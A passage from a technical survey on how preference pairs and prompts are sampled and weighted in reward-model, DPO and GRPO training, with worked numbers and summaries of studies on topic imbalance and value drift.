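Drawing one random pair from a prompt's nine responses and reusing it in every pass leaves the other seven out of training. If a new pair is drawn in each pass, the model will have seen 8.3 of the nine on average after ten passes. The two methods are equivalent for a reward model that trains for a single pass. With more passes and new draws, the model sees the same pair from a two-response prompt every time but usually a new pair from a nine-response prompt, so it will probably start memorising the short response lists first.

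Capping the number of pairs per prompt is a compromise between using one pair and using all of them. SHP-2 has a similar cap on comments per Reddit post. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a cap on pairs to keep an experiment fair. They compared ways of mixing a model's own responses with those of other models. The mixes made four, six or ten pairs available per prompt, so they drew four pairs per prompt from each.

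The choice of pairs also matters. By the earlier calculation for a reward model with a single coefficient, all 36 pairs from a nine-response prompt are worth 10.8 independent pairs. Four random pairs are worth 3.3, and four pairs that share no responses are worth 4. So a developer who can use only a few pairs per prompt should avoid repeating responses across pairs.

### Taking the best and the worst

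Many DPO datasets keep only the highest-rated and lowest-rated response to each prompt. This gives every prompt one pair, but the best and worst of nine responses form a quite different pair from a prompt's only two responses.

Keeping one pair per prompt, the best and worst responses, removes much of the imbalance but not all of it. Suppose people care slightly about caution and rank responses as the Plackett-Luce model describes. The average difference in caution between the best and worst of nine responses is then 2.7 times the difference between the two responses on a two-response prompt. A Bradley-Terry reward model that treats both kinds of pair alike will estimate a preference 2.7 times too strong on the nine-response prompts. In the 100-prompt dataset, those prompts would supply 10% of the pairs, but if the model fits a single caution coefficient to all the prompts, they would affect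 it as much as a 23% share of ordinary pairs would.

Longer lists also supply better winners. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of nine responses is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the better of two only 0.6. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the winner's quality matters most. They had a reward model sort five responses per prompt into tiers from best to worst, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one pair per prompt. They evaluated the model mainly by its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

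With UltraFeedback prompts, pairing the best response with the worst gave a win rate of 36.5%. Replacing the worst response with the one just below the best lowered the win rate only to 33.6%, while keeping the worst and replacing the best with the second-worst lowered it to 25.8%. When Pan and colleagues held the winners fixed and widened the quality gap by changing the losers, the win rate rose by only about one point. Best-worst selection may therefore teach the model better answers on topics with longer lists, even though every prompt supplies one pair.

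Pairs with a large gap in the model's own scores are poor choices for labelling. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts from a model that had already had some DPO training. They computed the model's score gap for all 28 pairs per prompt, then picked one pair to label. Picking the pair with the smallest gap worked better than taking two random responses, and picking the pair with the largest gap worked worse. The model already ranked 63% of the largest-gap pairs correctly, compared with 55% of the smallest-gap pairs. This fits how DPO works, since a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the gradient.

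### Choosing different responses before labelling

Near-duplicates waste labels, so a developer may want to pick two distinct responses before anyone judges them. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, propose a method for this called AEPO. It generates up to 128 responses to a prompt and chooses the two, y and y′, that maximize

typicality(y) + typicality(y′) − λ · similarity(y, y′).

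A response's typicality is its average similarity to the other responses, used as a rough proxy for quality. The last term penalizes pairs of similar responses, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In the earlier case of nine answers, eight were nearly identical. If those eight have a similarity of 1 to one another and 0.5 to the ninth, each common answer has a typicality of 0.83 and the unusual one has 0.44. A pair of common answers then scores 1.67 − λ, while a pair with one common and one unusual answer scores 1.28 − 0.5λ. The method picks the second pair, which gives the useful contrast, only if λ is above 0.78. With a smaller λ, it uses the label on two nearly identical answers.

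Jinnai and Honda tested several values of λ on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using reward models as both annotator and judge. With λ = 0, the trained model beat its starting point on 55.3% of a set of general instructions, below the 57.1% from two random responses. With λ = 1, it won on 60.3%. AEPO also raised the win rate on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts from 68.3% to 71.6%, but it made little difference on the helpfulness prompts.

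AEPO selects one pair per prompt, so it weights prompts equally, just as picking a random pair would. It is meant for developers who have not yet paid for labels. If a forum post had 50 comments that people had already voted on, AEPO would discard 48 of them.

### Choosing prompts

Some methods drop whole prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample five responses per prompt, score them with a reward model, and convert each score difference into a preference probability. A prompt's preference variance is the average of

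(σ(r_i − r_j) − 1/2)²

over all its pairs. Two responses with equal scores contribute 0, a pair three points apart contributes 0.20, and the largest possible value is 0.25. The greeting-like question "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because its answers are all much the same, whereas a request for help with hacking can get anything from a refusal to full instructions.

Guo and colleagues bound the size of a prompt's DPO gradient by a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, computed from the model's current scores. If the bound is meant to apply to labelled pairs, it can't hold at the first training step. DPO starts with equal scores, so the variance is zero, yet every labelled pair still pushes its winner up and its loser down. A second version of the bound uses the reward model's scores and adds error terms for disagreement between the reward model and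 the model in training. Those terms can be large early on, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the bounds are.

Training on the highest-variance prompts gave modest gains in these experiments. On UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.2% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 after training on the highest-variance half of the prompts, 34.9% with a random half and 34.8% with the lowest-variance half. The gap was wider with prompts from real chatbot users, where the corresponding scores were 36.2%, 33.6% and 32.9%. In another test, training on the top 10% of prompts gave 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in that test as human, but GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings.

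He et al. scored five responses per prompt from 0 to 9 and found the opposite, getting the best results from prompts whose scores varied least. The two results may be compatible. Guo et al. sampled all five responses from one model, so low variance probably meant five versions of the same answer. He et al. took theirs from different models, which would give distinct answers even when the scores were close, and high variance there could mean that a weak model had failed completely. They also found that training on pairs two or three points apart worked better than training on pairs one point apart or at least four apart.

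Selecting prompts can change the balance of topics more than any rule for picking pairs. If a developer keeps the 50 highest-variance prompts out of 100 and all ten cooking prompts are among them, cooking's share doubles from 10% to 20%. Unequal response counts also make the selection less fair, because a variance estimated from one pair is much noisier than one from 36 pairs, so prompts with two responses will turn up too often at both extremes of the ranking. Generating the same number of responses for every prompt, as both teams did, avoids this.

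### More prompts or longer lists?

The main experiments on response lists test whether a model learns more from several responses per prompt than from two. Within each training run, every prompt has the same number of responses, so these experiments can't show what happens when some prompts have more than others.

Song and colleagues ran an early comparison with a fixed number of labelled responses. They started with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has two responses per prompt, and added more from two other language models. They trained models on 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three, or 12,000 with four, so every dataset had 48,000 responses. A separate reward model scored the trained models' answers.

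| Training method and model | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, LLaMA-7B | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| Imitating the top response, LLaMA-7B | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |
| PRO, OPT-1.3B | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| Imitating the top response, OPT-1.3B | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |

Longer lists did better in every row. The theory of overlapping pairs predicts this if people want the same thing on every prompt. Under the earlier assumptions, 12,000 rankings of four responses carry as much information as about 46,000 independent pairs, nearly twice as much as 24,000 two-response prompts.

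But comparisons between responses can't explain the whole gain. Models that only imitated the top response, with no comparisons, improved by 1.5 points for LLaMA-7B and 2.4 for OPT-1.3B, probably because the best of four responses tends to be better than the best of two. A reward model had re-ranked all the responses, including those people had originally compared, so the experiment doesn't show how much human rankings of longer lists would have helped.

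Differences of about one point may also be noise. Song and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B with only one random seed. With four responses per prompt, its PRO score fell from 57.50 to 56.42 when they raised the number of prompts from 12,000 to 16,000, though more data should not have hurt. All runs had 4,000 training steps, so with equal batch sizes, the model went through the 12,000-prompt dataset twice as often as the 24,000-prompt one.

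List length also changed the balance between PRO's ranking loss and its β-weighted term for imitating the top response. When all scores are equal, the ranking loss grows from 0.69 for two responses to 3.18 for four, a factor of 4.6. Longer lists therefore made ranking more important relative to imitation if β stayed fixed, but less important if β followed the original PRO paper's rule, which raised it ninefold. Either way, the runs differed in this balance as well as in how they divided the responses among prompts.

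Jinnai and Honda found a limit to the benefit of longer lists. They also fixed the number of labelled responses, but trained DPO only on the best and worst response to each prompt. Labelling four responses for half the prompts did slightly better than labelling two for every prompt, with win rates of 58.2% versus 57.1% on general instructions and 69.4% versus 68.3% on harmlessness. With eight responses for a quarter of the prompts, the harmlessness win rate fell to 64.2%, though helpfulness improved. With 128 responses for one sixty-fourth of the prompts, the win rate on general instructions fell to 52.9%.

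The loss at larger list sizes is unsurprising, because a best-worst pair from 128 responses uses 128 labels to produce one comparison, and the model is trained on very few prompts. A method that used the whole list would waste fewer labels, but it still couldn't teach the model about topics that had dropped out of the data.

### Which loss uses a long list best?

Liu and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and compared losses on lists of eight responses. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and to answer Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair in each list, and each response's label was its average chance of winning. The same reward model then judged the trained models' answers against reference answers.

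| Loss | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, weighted equally | 88.5% | 91.1% |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.3% | 90.6% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 75.4% | 73.2% |

Plackett-Luce did no better than splitting the list into pairs, although Zhu and colleagues had shown that using whole rankings gives more precise estimates when people's choices follow the Plackett-Luce model. Liu and colleagues suggest the reason is that Plackett-Luce forces a complete order on the responses and ignores how far apart they are. Labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce the same Plackett-Luce loss as labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, even though the responses in the second list are nearly tied. LiPO-λ gives such close pairs little weight.

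Human raters also favoured LiPO-λ. When they compared three summaries of a post, they chose LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, the pairwise method's 19% and the Plackett-Luce model's 16%, and had no preference in the remaining cases. Its lead was smaller for helpfulness, where raters chose the three methods 27%, 20% and 20% of the time. On the OpenAssistant prompts with three ranked responses, an AI judge gave LiPO-λ a win rate of 27.1% and the pairwise loss 25.5%. The test set had only 155 prompts, so the difference is two or three answers.

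Liu and colleagues also varied the list size for summaries. Most losses performed better with lists of more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists got longer. One possible reason is that long lists have more pairs of nearly equal responses, and much of the gradient from the other losses goes toward separating those pairs.

### GroupDPO

Leng and colleagues ran a newer and larger comparison, on models of 4, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They collected responses to each prompt from a pool of 16 models and scored them with a reward model. For the two smaller models, they put the eight highest-scoring responses in a positive set and the eight lowest-scoring in a negative set. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they put four in each set. They then discarded the scores and trained only on which set each response belonged to.

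They tested five objectives. Ordinary DPO used one random positive and one random negative, while the other four used the whole group: the all-pairs average, MPO, the softmax contrast, and a margin loss that compares the average score of the positives with that of the negatives. The table gives average scores over tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following, and includes a separate DPO run on the best and worst responses.

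| Model | Before preference training | Random pair | Best-worst pair | All pairs | Other group objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 32.0 to 32.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.0 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 50.9 to 51.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 57.5 to 58.8 |

Leng and colleagues' conclusion that groups consistently beat single pairs holds for the two OLMo models but not for Gemma, where no group objective did better than a random pair.

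Most of the gain came from mathematics. For OLMo-3-7B, all-pairs training beat random-pair training by 5.7 points on mathematics and 2.0 on everything else. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the differences were 6.8 and 0.5. Checkpoint selection may have contributed to this, because the team tested each model on mathematics every 100 steps and reported either the checkpoint that scored best on it or the final one, whichever had the better overall result.

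On both OLMo models, training on the best and worst responses closed more than half of the gap between using a random pair and using all pairs. Tuning might have closed more of the gap, since the reported best-worst runs all use the same value of DPO's β, while the team tried four values for the other objectives on the two smaller models. A developer who can use only one pair per prompt therefore loses less than the main comparison suggests, at least when a reward model can identify the best and worst responses.

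The group methods also trained on more responses. Every run took 1,139 steps with 128 prompts per step, but a random-pair run used two responses per prompt and an all-pairs run used 16, or eight on the largest model. The loss included a term for imitating positive responses, so all-pairs training on the smaller models imitated eight positive responses per prompt, while random-pair training imitated one. A model that only imitated the positives scored 42.7 on OLMo-3-7B, so imitation alone doesn't explain the group methods' results. But the imitation term was essential. Without it, and with β at 2, Gemma's average fell to 17.5 under all-pairs training and 24.1 under random-pair training, both below the untrained model's 27.9.

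On OLMo-3-7B, most group objectives performed better as the group grew from two responses to eight. With 16 responses, they performed only slightly better than with eight, or slightly worse. That change is small given that the number of pairs quadruples, from 16 with four positives and four negatives to 64 with eight of each.

Large groups used to be hard to test because all the responses had to fit in memory together. Leng and colleagues avoid this by first scoring the responses without storing the data needed to compute gradients. They use the scores to calculate a fixed multiplier for each response, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers that response's score, and then train on the responses one at a time. Splitting the group into pairs also saves memory, but a response in eight pairs then has to go through the model eight times. A prompt weight would also be easy to apply with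 Leng and colleagues' method, since scaling all of a prompt's multipliers by one number has the same effect as weighting its loss.

### Why averaging all pairs reduces noise

Leng and colleagues explain the advantage of all-pairs training with a short proof. Let g_pair be the gradient from one random positive and one random negative response to a prompt, and g_all the average gradient over all such pairs. Every pair is equally likely to be drawn, so the expected value of g_pair for that prompt is g_all. Both therefore have the same average over the whole dataset, μ. The noise in the random-pair gradient splits into two parts:

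E‖g_pair − μ‖² = E‖g_all − μ‖² + E‖g_pair − g_all‖².

The first term on the right is the noise from randomly drawing a prompt, and the second is the noise from randomly drawing one of that prompt's pairs. Averaging all the pairs removes the second term. Since that term can't be negative, g_all is never noisier than g_pair. In a plot for OLMo-3-7B, all-pairs training had smaller and steadier gradients than random-pair training, as expected from the proof.

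The two methods give prompts the same weight on average, so any advantage of using all pairs over a random pair in these experiments has to come from less noise and more responses.

Averaging all 64 pairs of 8 positive and 8 negative responses helps less than the number of pairs might suggest. At the start of DPO, all scores are equal, so every pair has the same weight in the gradient. The average gradient then depends only on the average positive and the average negative, so eight pairs that use each response once give exactly the same average. The other 56 pairs add nothing until the scores have moved apart.

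With a fixed amount of compute, spreading responses over more prompts may be better. One prompt with 16 responses takes about as much compute as eight prompts with two each. If A is the noise from the choice of prompt and B is the noise from the choice of pair, the noise is A with one prompt and (A + B)/8 with eight. Spreading is therefore better whenever B is less than seven times A. At equal scores, B reaches seven times A only if responses to the same prompt have gradients no more alike than those of responses to different prompts. Gradients for the same prompt usually have a lot in common, although some of that cancels when training subtracts the negative response's gradient from the positive's. So a developer with plenty of labelled prompts may gain little from long lists, while one with few prompts has more reason to use every response.

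Leng and colleagues ran one experiment in which prompts had different numbers of pairs. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and a program sorted them into right and wrong. All-pairs training averaged 46.6 on mathematics tests and random-pair training 45.7, while the other three group objectives reached 47.3 to 47.6. Four right and four wrong answers make 16 pairs, but one right and seven wrong make only seven, so pooling the pairs would have given the evenly split problems more than twice the weight of the one-to-seven problems at the start of training. The all-pairs objective averages within each problem, so the experiment does not show whether that extra weight would have changed what the model learned.

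## Do topics with many responses come to dominate the values a model learns?

A developer who complains that a dataset has too much cooking in it could mean that it has too many cooking prompts, too many responses to each one, or too many preference pairs about cooking. A topic can be small by one measure and large by another. In the running example, cooking has 10% of the prompts and 80% of the pairs, because

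share of pairs = share of prompts × (topic's pairs per prompt / dataset's pairs per prompt),

which is 10% × 36/4.5.

Per-prompt averaging corrects for prompts with many responses, but if a developer wrote too many medical prompts, only topic weights will help.

### From posts to pairs on Reddit

In the SHP data from Stanford NLP, the engineering forum has 16.3% of the pairs and the social science forum 0.8%. If the 18 communities had equal shares, each would have 5.6%.

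These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from long threads, because they include the number of pairs in each community but not the number of posts. Suppose engineering has the maximum of 7,500 posts, or 8.4 pairs per post. Social science has 3,041 pairs, and every post in the dataset has at least one, so it has at most 3,041 posts. If it has that many, most of the 21-fold gap in pairs comes from pairs per post. But if social science posts also average 8.4 pairs, there are only about 360 of them, and the whole gap comes from the number of posts. Each row of the dataset includes the post's ID and community, so anyone who downloads it could count the posts in each community with a few lines of code.

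The number of pairs per post also depends on votes. Both comments in a pair need a score of at least 2, so a community with more voters can produce more pairs from the same number of comments.

A topic with many responses per prompt can dominate a model's values only if response counts vary with topic and the preferred level of some trait, such as how readily the model refuses, differs between topics. The model also has to carry that trait from one topic to another instead of learning it separately for each.

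Forum data probably meet the condition on counts. Many other datasets have nearly equal response counts, so any imbalance between their topics comes mainly from the choice of prompts. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (*When Data Is the Algorithm*, 2025) used a language model to label every pair in five open DPO datasets by type of task. Requests for information make up 51% of HelpSteer, 49% of UltraFeedback and 37 to 38% of two broader mixtures, ORPO and TuluDPO. The fifth dataset contains only code. Because the researchers counted pairs, their figures don't distinguish a topic with many prompts from one with many pairs per prompt.

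A larger share of the training data doesn't reliably make a model better at a topic. Mathematics makes up 29% of ORPO and 17% of TuluDPO. Two models, each trained separately on both datasets with the same settings, did better on one mathematics test (GSM8K) after training on ORPO but better on another (MATH) after training on TuluDPO.

### Do topics want different things?

An audit of the values in a dataset can end up measuring its subject matter instead. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of human values from the philosophical literature. Five annotators sorted 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, into these categories. They agreed well (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and a classifier trained on their labels was right about 80% of the time.

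| Category | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Information seeking | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Justice and rights | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

The chosen and rejected responses have almost the same profile. The method would probably produce similar profiles even if annotators' choices depended on values, though those choices may also have had little to do with values. The categories mostly describe what the user wants, so a question about which branch of the military is largest counts as wisdom and knowledge, whatever the answer. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation differ only in the final reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. In longer conversations, its input was probably the same for both versions.

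The table is more useful for showing which topics are rare, and a rare topic can still have a large effect under pair expansion. Prompts about justice and rights make up only 1.8% of the total, but they would supply 39% of the pairs if they had nine responses each and all other prompts had two. This doesn't happen in HH-RLHF, which has two responses per prompt.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, came closer to measuring what people prefer. They trained a small network (a sparse autoencoder) to describe the difference between two responses using about four of 32 possible features. They used a language model to put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

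Across seven datasets, people's preferences often conflict. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14. Reddit users favour slang (+7) and jokes in place of advice (+3), while annotators for PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested subjects, favour a neutral, formal tone (+9).

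These are conflicts between datasets, which differ in their annotators, instructions and responses as well as their topics. A Reddit user and a paid annotator might disagree about jokes on every topic. Movva and colleagues also pooled all the Reddit communities, taking at most 1,000 pairs from each so that none would dominate the features. The cap evens out the topics, but a busy post can still supply many of its community's pairs.

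One of their side experiments suggests that preferences differ less between topics within a dataset. If people wanted very different things on different prompts, a model should predict their choices better when it can adjust each feature's effect to the prompt. This adjustment raised average accuracy only from 0.717 to 0.726, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was larger for HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674, which makes sense because that dataset mixes ordinary requests with attempts to get harmful answers. These simple models may have missed some of the differences, but the result is evidence against the idea that people prefer a different style for every topic.

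### What carries over from one topic to another?

Judgments about content seem to transfer poorly between topics. Stanford NLP reports that a single 3-billion-parameter model trained on all of SHP picks the preferred comment 72 to 73% of the time overall, and between 65% and 80% in individual communities. But it warns that a model trained on one community will do poorly on an unrelated one, such as a model trained on cooking preferences and applied to questions about cars. If a model learns mostly cooking-specific judgments from a long cooking thread, the thread's extra weight should do little harm elsewhere.

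The warning doesn't include figures for how poor the accuracy is, though. Accuracy would be about 50%, the same as guessing, if nothing the model learned carried over to the new topic, and it could be lower if the model carried over a preference that people don't share on that topic.

Accuracy did fall below chance in a case involving refusals. Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on LMArena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2. It picked the right response on 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. It had learned from the votes to score refusals low, even on prompts it had never seen. When the team reversed the labels on the 1,000 examples that most strongly showed the preference against refusing, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. The data came from releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering, so a fairly small group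 of examples had a large effect.

The change in how the model judged refusals spread from one set of risky requests to another, but its accuracy on mathematics, instruction following and other subjects changed by no more than the margin of error. The experiment reversed labels, which is a much stronger intervention than giving some prompts more weight.

One of Djuhera and colleagues' datasets is all code, which is an extreme case of one topic dominating. DPO on that dataset raised a Llama model's score on a coding test from 57.9 to 70.7. It also lowered the model's score on science questions from 55.0 to 45.1 and raised its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, from 46.8 to 56.2. A Qwen model trained on the same pairs improved at coding, but its scores on the other two tests each changed by less than half a point. Whether preferences about code affect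 performance on other tests therefore depends heavily on the model.

Preferences about style should carry over from one topic to another more easily than preferences about content, since a bulleted list looks much the same in a recipe as in legal advice. But Movva and colleagues found that people preferred structured formatting fairly consistently across datasets, and when a preference is the same across topics, changing the topics' weights won't reverse it. Tone and refusal look riskier because people disagree about them and a model can recognise them on any topic. Caution may be similarly risky, although nobody seems to have measured how far it carries over.

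A model may also learn too general a lesson from a narrow set of prompts. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. Most of the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so raising it was a distraction. Dislike of environmentalism probably doesn't explain the drop, since 75% of the annotators identify as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues worry that a reward model could learn to penalise the subject even where it matters. They didn't test this, but if it happens, long response lists on unrelated prompts would make it worse by adding many more pairs in which the response that emphasises sustainability loses.

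### When do a model's values change?

Preference training may have less influence on a model's opinions than the supervised fine-tuning before it, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages. At regular checkpoints, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They sampled five answers to each question, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

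Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the opinions the models expressed. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on the synthetic Alpaca dataset instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points and left the probability of a neutral one almost unchanged.

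Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed the model's stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is fair for DPO but less so for SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. DPO moved no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics they tabulate for UltraFeedback, while SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points.

The researchers attribute this to the datasets, in which the chosen and rejected responses usually take the same position and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had a language model write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supporting response as better in one set of runs and the opposing response as better in another. When they favoured the supporting responses, DPO increased the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO increased it by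 15. PPO, which trains a model using a reward model's scores, left support unchanged. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposing immigration.

A long list of responses can teach a model a position only if the responses differ on it. If nine answers to a question about immigration all take the same side, they make 36 pairs but teach the model nothing about which side to take. They could still teach it a lot about formatting and tone. So if unequal response counts do distort a model, the effect should show up in its style before its opinions, at least with ordinary datasets.

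Bhatia and colleagues didn't vary the number of responses. They also trained on all 11 topics in the same direction within each run, so the experiment can't show whether pairs about immigration would have changed the model's position on, say, abortion.

Research on dataset size gives another reason to doubt that the topic with the most pairs always dominates. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that a reward model trained on 10,000 examples from the safety dataset SafeRLHF could outperform one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. But they trained a separate model on each dataset, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a mixture, where the 140,000 pairs would have 14 times the weight of the 10,000.

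### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

Instead of choosing a weight for each topic in advance, a developer can let the training program raise the weight of whichever topic the model fits worst. This is the idea behind Group Robust Preference Optimization, from Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. (Its initials, GRPO, more often refer to an unrelated method, group relative policy optimization.) Ramesh and colleagues mainly had groups of people in mind, but they note that the groups can also be topics. The objective is to minimise

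the largest value of L_g over all groups g,

where L_g is the average DPO loss on group g's pairs.

The program keeps a weight α_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it

- draws a random pair from the whole dataset and notes its group g
- multiplies α_g by exp(η · N · loss / N_g), where N is the total number of pairs, N_g is the group's number of pairs and η is a step size
- rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again
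- updates the model with that pair's gradient, multiplied by N · α_g / N_g.

Dividing by N_g cancels the advantage of having more pairs. In the running example, the program draws a cooking pair 80% of the time and multiplies its gradient by 1.25α, while it draws a medical pair 20% of the time and multiplies its gradient by 5α. If α is 0.5 for both topics, each has half the influence. A cooking prompt with nine responses would still outweigh a cooking prompt with two, so the developer would also need to average within prompts.

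In tests with survey opinions from different populations, Ramesh and colleagues improved results for the worst-served groups and narrowed the differences between groups. They also concede that focusing on the worst group may be too conservative and could reduce average performance. In the model with a single caution coefficient, this focus prevents the model from learning anything about caution. The coefficient settles at zero, where the model treats both topics equally, because moving it in either direction would increase the loss for one of them. A language model can avoid this with Ramesh and colleagues' method, which adds the group's name to the prompt so that the model can learn a separate preference for each group.

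Noise is a further problem, because a group can have a high loss that more training won't reduce. If people are evenly split on every pair in a topic, the loss can't fall below 0.69 on average. On a topic where 90% of people agree on each pair, it can fall to 0.33. The program keeps shifting weight to the divided topic even after the model has learned all it can there. With a step size of 0.01 and losses at these two levels, the divided topic's weight relative to the other's would grow about 40-fold in 1,000 steps.

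Small groups make this worse. A topic with 30 pairs in a dataset of 30,000 comes up once in 1,000 draws, and each time the program multiplies its loss and gradient by 1,000. A few wrong labels could then move the whole model. Shen and colleagues found that reward models kept 79 to 95% of their best accuracy after 30% of the labels had been reversed, but they spread the errors evenly over large datasets, where mistakes tend to cancel out. Mistakes are less likely to cancel out among 30 pairs, so a developer would be wise to cap the weight of small groups or merge them.

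All of this requires topic labels. Procaccia and colleagues note that their method, which weights each item by how distinctive it is, can treat a question and its answer as one item. Used this way, it would reduce the influence of a topic with many items without anyone having to define the topics. They tested the method on a single prompt, so its effect on the balance between topics is unknown.

### An experiment that changes only the counts

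There is direct evidence that pairs are unevenly spread over topics on Reddit, that preferences about tone and refusal conflict between datasets, and that a reward model can apply a learned preference about refusal to new prompts. These findings suggest but don't show that long lists of responses on one topic change a model's values on another. A single experiment could test this by changing the number of responses on one topic while keeping everything else the same, which none of these studies did.

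The experiment needs a trait that is easy to measure, such as whether an answer is a bulleted list or prose. The developer collects 5,000 prompts about gardening and 5,000 about careers, and generates nine answers to each, some as lists and some as prose. An automatic judge ranks the answers by quality plus a bonus for format. The developer sets the bonus so that lists win 80% of the list-against-prose pairs on gardening and 20% on careers.

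Career prompts keep two of their nine answers, drawn at random, while the gardening prompts vary as follows.

| Answers per gardening prompt | Weight of a gardening prompt (career prompt: 1) | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Nothing (baseline) |
| 9, averaged per prompt | 1 | More examples, same weight |
| 2, with the pair's loss multiplied by 36 | 36 | More weight, same examples |
| 9, with all pairs pooled | 36 | Both |

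The developer then swaps the topics and repeats the last three conditions. With five random seeds per condition, that makes 35 training runs. Every batch should contain the same number of prompts from each topic, and the average weight should stay the same so that the updates don't become larger overall.

The main test uses a topic the model hasn't trained on, such as car repair. The developer writes each test answer as both a list and prose, with the same content, and measures how often the model prefers the list. If the model learned only one general preference about format, it would give lists a 78% chance of winning when the gardening prompts have many responses each, and 22% when the careers prompts do. With equal weights, the chance would be 50%. If the model keeps the topics fully separate, swapping the response counts should make little difference on car repair.

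Testing at several checkpoints would show whether an early effect fades, as it did in Byrd and Lipton's image classifiers. Comparing the two middle rows of the table would show whether any effect comes from the extra examples or from the extra weight, which is the only one of the two that per-prompt averaging can correct.

A planted preference for lists may be easier to learn than a real one, so a second test should use real votes. A developer could train one reward model on every SHP pair and another on one random pair per post, redrawn in each pass. Both would train on the same posts for the same number of updates. Stanford NLP has already tried a similar test on SHP's cooking forum, where a model did better on most test pairs after training with at most five pairs per post. But that model also trained only on pairs in which one comment had at least twice the other's score, so the improvement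 may have come from clearer labels. The test also covered only one forum, so it couldn't show whether the busiest topics had been shaping the model's judgments about the others.

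## How are prompts weighted when a model is trained on groups of its own responses?

When a model trains on its own responses, the developer decides how many each prompt gets, whereas on a forum readers decide. Developers usually choose the same number for every prompt, but some prompts still change the model far more than others.

### From a group of responses to an update

The most widely used method of this kind is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and co-authors introduced in 2024 to improve models at mathematics. It handles each prompt in five steps:

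1. The model writes a group of G responses, often 8 or 16.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker scores each response.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from every score.
4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is each response's advantage.
5. It raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

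Suppose a checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and one of eight answers is correct. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If four answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how large the resulting update is. For a group with k correct answers it equals

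σ · (average gradient for the correct answers − average gradient for the wrong ones), where σ = √(k(G−k)) / G.

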